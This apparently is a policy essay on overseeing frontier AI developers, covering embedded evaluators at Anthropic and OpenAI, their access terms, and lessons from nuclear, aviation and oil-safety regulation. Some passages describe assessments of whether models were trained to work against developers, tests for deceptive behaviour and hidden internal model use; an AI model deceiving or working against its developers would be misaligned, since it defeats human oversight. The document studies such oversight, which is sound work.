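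Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models are off limits. Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. Other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects, cannot see what the six evaluators see.

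The fear has some basis, since METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, they probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

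METR has already used its freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check much of the basis for METR's conclusion.

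Money may constrain METR less than it does the US government. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, around seven times what the US centre gets in a year, although it may spend the money over several years.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because banks cannot choose or remove their examiners, and nuclear plants cannot choose or remove their resident inspectors. Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of its research that AI performs. Having several evaluators would make it harder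 for the company to drop one quietly.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Each assessor has a different task and terms.

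Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI would be able to detect such behaviour. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI authorises, although it can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

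Another condition bars Apollo from publishing anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. An employee may therefore be able to tell an assessor about a danger, but OpenAI has some control over whether the public hears of it. The FAA's engineers had a related problem at Boeing, whose guidelines limited when unit members could contact them directly.

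Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest account of the terms on which it works with a developer. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, beginning in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to find deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member involved and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

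Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will get the full report, but Transluce may not publish results about such models. This is a serious gap for the public because a company's most capable model may be used internally for months before release, or never be released. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader scope. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment, and points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own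 safety commitments.

Other critics focus on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Problems often show up first in such messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

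According to Mowshowitz, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance, but they had also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and knew what access such work needs. OpenAI had reportedly accused them of sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not that accusation was fair, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

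No law obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to give these evaluators documents, interviews or more time, and neither company has to act on what they find. More access would not solve every problem. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR's team had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

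## Which lessons carry over to overseeing AI developers

The accident record suggests that a government should build expertise before an accident, pay specialists outside its normal salary scales, separate safety regulation from promotion of the industry, keep enough skill to check the work it delegates, have a legal right to information, and put inspectors on site. These lessons come from industries with physical plants and decades of engineering practice. AI developers make software that changes every few months, so a government needs to test each lesson before adopting it.

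### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Writers on AI policy often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison, along with the main criticisms of it. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology. They add that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

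Most of these criticisms concern weapons, treaties and proposals for an international AI agency like the IAEA. They are weaker against comparisons with civil nuclear power, which is partly why Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) chose that comparison in *Catastrophic Liability*. Hatz also argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful where it fails, because we learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

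Hatz found that works on domestic safety regulation were fairly optimistic about adapting proven models, such as the US nuclear and aviation regulators. The accident record is a reason for more caution. For example, *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for FAA-style approval of AI models, supports its choice of the FAA by citing the low number of deaths in US commercial aviation, only two since 2010. That count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in crashes of the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

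### Few developers, few standards and hidden use

An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch than most safety regulators do. There are roughly five frontier developers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The companies' products are harder to track, though. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that developers were already updating their models almost weekly, and recommended regulating the company rather than each model. Boeing changed the 737 MAX's MCAS software after analysing its safety, which shows the danger of losing track of versions.

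AI also lacks settled engineering standards. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counted 345 international standards for aerospace, totalling roughly 3,450 pages. For advanced AI it found only 12 requests for standards, all still under discussion. An aviation engineer can ask whether a hazardous failure is rarer than 1 in 10 million, but no agreed test gives a comparable figure for the chance that a model will deceive its users. An AI regulator therefore needs researchers who can develop tests, as well as inspectors who can apply them.

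Finally, a developer can use a model internally long before releasing it. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that companies may use their best systems internally for long periods to speed up research, out of regulators' sight. An airliner carries no passengers until the FAA certifies it, but an AI model can be writing code and running experiments before its developer applies for approval. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use among the main obstacles to its scheme, and proposes requiring companies to get permission before training a large model.

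### Hiring while the models change

Models can change a great deal while a government hires someone to test them. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The US offshore oil and gas bureaus once took an average of 197 days, or about 6.5 months, to hire a petroleum engineer. At METR's rate, that is

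6.5 / 3.6 ≈ 1.8 doublings

or growth by a factor of 2^1.8 ≈ 3.5. If the best models could do 27-hour tasks when a manager asked for a new tester, they could do 94-hour tasks, more than two weeks' work for a person, by the time the tester arrived.

Meeting the federal government's 80-day hiring target would cut the factor to about 1.7. Training matters more, because the Bureau of Land Management needed 12 to 18 months to recruit, train and certify an entry-level engineer or inspector. Time horizons would grow by a factor of 10 to 32 over that period.

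Much of what new testers know would still be useful, such as how to design an experiment or recognise an evasive answer, and their colleagues would have kept working in the meantime. A model with 3.5 times the time horizon is not necessarily 3.5 times as dangerous or as hard to test. The 197-day figure comes from another profession and is more than a decade old, and the doubling may slow down.

The example shows that a job description, a training course or a set of tests can be out of date before the recruit starts. An agency should therefore hire people who learn quickly, not only those who know the current tests. Stein and colleagues also suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts, with contracts agreed in advance, so an agency can call on them at short notice.

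Legislation is slower still. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained of this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, observing that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### Building expertise before an accident

After a disaster, an agency can receive money faster than it can hire. Two and a half years after Deepwater Horizon, the offshore safety bureau had filled only about a quarter of its additional inspector posts in the Gulf.

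Drug regulators also grew mainly after disasters. *Certified Safe* describes how an American company sold a liquid medicine in 1937 after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to send out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover what was left. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects.

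Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, argue for building public capacity sooner. They compared British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, and found that regulation of medicines and finance developed haphazardly after scandals. Their best argument is that a regulator may need legal powers to collect proof of harm, which governments often say they will wait for before regulating.

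The report cites Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 as an example of acting early. The Act set long-term targets and a system for tracking them, and the government later raised the main target from an 80% cut in emissions to 100% without replacing the system. Officials can estimate a country's emissions fairly well, but they have no similar measure of the danger from a future AI model. The report draws on interviews, workshops and published research, so it shows how these regimes developed but cannot show that early regulation works better.

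An AI regulator also has to decide which experts to hire without knowing what the first serious accident will look like, which is a reason to start with a varied team. The uncertainty doesn't justify waiting, because a government with no experts of its own may overreact when something goes wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said he wants to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that nuclear power faced, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark's company would benefit from lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable.

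This lesson carries over to AI, and it is more urgent there because models change quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build a strong team of testers in a few years without a disaster to prompt it.

### Paying enough, for a small team

Special pay rates probably helped the Interior Department keep some of its petroleum engineers. AI companies' salaries are at least as hard to match as the oil industry's were, but an AI regulator would need far fewer people.

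Stein and colleagues estimated that a body auditing advanced AI in the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of staff. They took the number of auditing staff at other US regulators and scaled it to the size of the US generative AI industry, which then had revenue of $25 billion a year. Scaling from the 1,800 staff in aviation gave an estimate of 600 to 900, while the 1,200 for medical devices gave 100 to 200 and the 40 for cybersecurity at nuclear plants gave 1,250 to 2,000. They call these figures rough, and the wide range supports that. Because the method ties staff to revenue, it would also double the regulator's size if revenue doubled, even if the same five companies released the same number of models.

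Another approach is to estimate how many staff the work requires. Stein and colleagues assume that examining a model for one kind of threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Four teams of 12 could cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Testing all five companies at once would take 240 people. At $300,000 each, including benefits and office space, they would cost $72 million a year, a little less than the British institute's whole budget. Doubling that to compete with company salaries would bring the total to $144 million, which a fee of about 0.14% of revenue would cover if the five companies together earned $100 billion a year.

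Pay may not be the main obstacle. Ball, who is sceptical of government regulators, wrote in 2025 that the British and American institutes had by most accounts hired capable experts. Ball suspected that fixed pay scales and slow hiring made recruitment harder for governments, but thought private bodies would also struggle to find these experts. Since then, the US centre has had more trouble with its leadership than with competing with company salaries.

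The case for special pay therefore carries over, but the pay has to come with stable jobs and useful work. Special pay also won't make an agency act, as the Federal Reserve's slow response to problems at Silicon Valley Bank shows.

### Separating safety from promotion

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) collected royalties from the wells whose safety it oversaw, and Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The US centre and the EU's AI Office have similar conflicts, because each promotes AI as well as testing or regulating it.

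Davies and Smakman think a regulator does worse when it must also promote growth or competitiveness. The British medicines regulator gets most of its funding from industry, and people they interviewed said that pressure to match faster regulators abroad might compromise safety. They also say that such duties bring little public benefit, but one of their own examples is mixed. Britain deregulated finance from the 1960s to the 1980s to make London the world's largest financial centre, which brought growth but, they say, also made the financial system less stable.

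With AI, much of the pressure comes from the top of government, which is trying to stay ahead of China, so moving the testers to another department would not remove that pressure. The testers would need legal protection for publishing unwelcome results, and leaders the president could not easily dismiss. Even a fixed term does not guarantee independence, as the removal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 shows.

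Ball also worries that a powerful central regulator would give other industries one place to lobby for restrictions on AI, since lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all lose work to it. A regulator with a narrow duty to prevent severe harm would be a less attractive target for them, and would have less reason to act as a promoter. Separation is therefore worth copying, but it would protect an AI regulator less than it would have protected MMS.

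### Checking work that others do

The lesson that carries over most directly is that a regulator that delegates work still needs to know enough to challenge it. The FAA delegated much of its work on the 737 MAX to Boeing and did not learn enough about MCAS to challenge the company. AI developers likewise do most of the testing on their own models, and Illinois will rely on private auditors from 2028. Proposals for overseeing AI developers differ mainly in how they would divide the work.

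*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments start with broad principles, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and require developers to find and develop the safety practices that meet them. The regulator would judge the results, for example by reviewing a safety case. Schuett and colleagues think it is much easier to judge whether a company's practices are good enough than to write detailed rules in advance. They expect rules to become more specific as safety practices become established, and accept that detailed rules might be better from the start if, for instance, academic researchers could develop safety measures as well as companies can. *Certified Safe* goes further and proposes that companies not be allowed to release a model until they have shown it is safe.

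The accident record supports part of this. MMS's rules had not kept up with deepwater drilling, and detailed AI rules would probably go out of date faster. But judging a company's plans is still hard. New Zealand's mines inspectors did not know how to apply a law that required "all practicable steps", and the buyers of the Nimrod safety case accepted unfinished work. Schuett and colleagues recognise this problem and say governments should urgently build enough expertise to make these judgements without outside help.

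Stein and colleagues would divide the auditing of AI developers between public and private auditors. They studied nine auditing regimes, eight of them American, in fields including aviation, accounting, medical software, telecoms and power-grid cybersecurity. Public bodies did more of the auditing where a failure could seriously hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to check, auditors needed sensitive information, or a few large companies dominated the market. Private auditors did more where products were numerous and tests were standard, as with radio devices.

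On this basis, government specialists, or experts they appoint, would run the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms would audit company management and security and run standard tests, under public supervision. This seems a sensible way to use scarce experts. But the study describes who audits what and doesn't measure whether the arrangements work. Aviation, one of its leading examples of strong public involvement, is also where the FAA delegated so much to Boeing.

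Ball prefers several private regulators, licensed by a government commission. Each would set standards and, at least once a year, audit the developers that chose to join. In return, those developers would be protected from most lawsuits over harm caused by people misusing their models. Ball argues that governments are slow to adopt new technology, and that Congress often fails to fund work it supports, such as enforcing export controls on AI chips. Companies might also share secrets more readily with a neutral private body. The US centre's small budget supports the point about funding, though the British institute's work is evidence against the point about technology.

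The weakness of Ball's plan is that companies would choose their own regulator. Before Deepwater Horizon, some oil companies called one district office after another until somebody approved their request. Ball's answer is that if the commission revoked a lax regulator's licence, every company it had certified would lose its legal protection. That would give companies a reason to avoid lax regulators, but it would also punish careful companies, so the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence. With only about five developers, each private regulator might have one or two clients and be afraid to lose them. The commission would still need experts of its own to notice that a regulator had become lax.

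AI tools could help with all these schemes. Ball expects them to write tests and monitor companies automatically. But a regulator would have to check the tools' work, and METR's investigators found that their AI agents were often wrong or overconfident. The regulator could, for example, plant known faults in a set of documents and count how many a tool finds. If a tool found 18 of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. The best tool might also come from a company under inspection. AI may reduce the number of people a regulator needs to read documents, but the regulator will still need people who can tell when a tool has missed something.

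### Information by right and inspectors on site

Companies in several of the accident cases withheld important information, as TEPCO did with its tsunami estimate. Unlike the regulators in those cases, AI testers can run the product themselves. But they can't tell from a finished model how the company trained it, what it has been doing inside the company, or which incidents staff have discussed. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to have a right to this kind of information, including access to companies' models, facilities and security systems. They also want public bodies to have access to what private auditors learn, since people with inside knowledge do not always share it, and they cite oil companies' research on climate change as an example.

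More access also raises the risk of leaks. An attacker could use a leaked report on a model's weaknesses, and a model might learn the answers to a secret test that got into its training data. Inspectors would therefore need security clearance and well-protected computers. Even so, a legal right to information is probably more important for AI than for aircraft or oil wells, because much can happen before release.

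Inspectors on site can find things a company does not report, such as the bypassed gas sensors at Pike River. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some AI regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Placing six at each of five companies would take only 30 people.

Resident inspectors' access to evidence matters more than their location. At a nuclear plant, they can watch a repair or walk into the control room. At an AI company, the evidence is mostly in code, internal messages and records of what the models did, and an on-site inspector with no right to read these would learn little. The field is also small, so inspectors and company staff may be friends or former colleagues. Regular rotation would help, as would specialists elsewhere who could correct a misjudgement like the one at Davis-Besse. With this access and these safeguards, the lesson carries over well.

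### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's position on inspectors has become stricter. Its June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have each developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to review its risk reports. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory testing that month, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

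In November, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside the companies by law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises the plan. Developers would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test it, and the government could block its training, internal use or release. These rules would address hidden internal use. Amodei also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. That is less than half the 197 days a hire takes, so the government would need its experts in place before the wait began.

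David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, had already objected in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator serves the companies it oversees. Sacks uses the phrase for a company that promotes rules to gain an advantage over its rivals, and he had accused Anthropic of this as early as October 2025. In August 2026 he compared federal testing to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*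 (2026). He warned that such delays would let China win.

Sacks also says that the main responsibility for safety lies with the companies. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he told CBS News, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Companies have some freedom to slow down, and Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. But a company that waits longer may lose customers to one that does not, and the government cannot rely on every company to hold back. MMS relied on a voluntary safety standard for years before the Macondo blowout.

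The warning about queues is more persuasive, because an understaffed testing agency could hold up useful products for months. A deadline would not solve this by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory federal tests that would let a company release its model if the testers missed the deadline. Under that rule, models could be released before an understaffed agency had finished testing them. The institute suggested that with so few companies, government testing could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

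Whether the rules would protect large companies, as Sacks claims, depends on which developers they cover. A $5 million audit would equal 0.025% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for a start-up with $50 million. New York's law avoids the heaviest of these burdens by covering only developers with revenue above $500 million. But Sacks's concern has a precedent. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that the old US airline regulator approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

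Townhall would rather let people sue, because companies would then pay according to the harm their products did. Ball objects that judges and juries with no particular knowledge of AI would end up writing the first standards, so lawsuits would shift the expertise gap from regulators to the courts.

Sacks has also disputed METR's independence, saying it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that METR gets some of its funding from a group whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, but notes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. METR has publicly contradicted one of Anthropic's risk reports, which is evidence against the company controlling it. But honest evaluators can still share a company's assumptions, as some regulators did before the accidents.

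Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and Clark sincerely believe what they say about AI's dangers. Even sincere people can propose rules that favour their own company, so the details of the rules matter more than the motives behind them. Townhall asks who hired the evaluator wearing the company badge. Anthropic currently hires its own. A law could instead have the government choose the evaluators, pay them from a compulsory fee and move them between companies. Anthropic would then have no more say over its evaluators than its rivals had over theirs.
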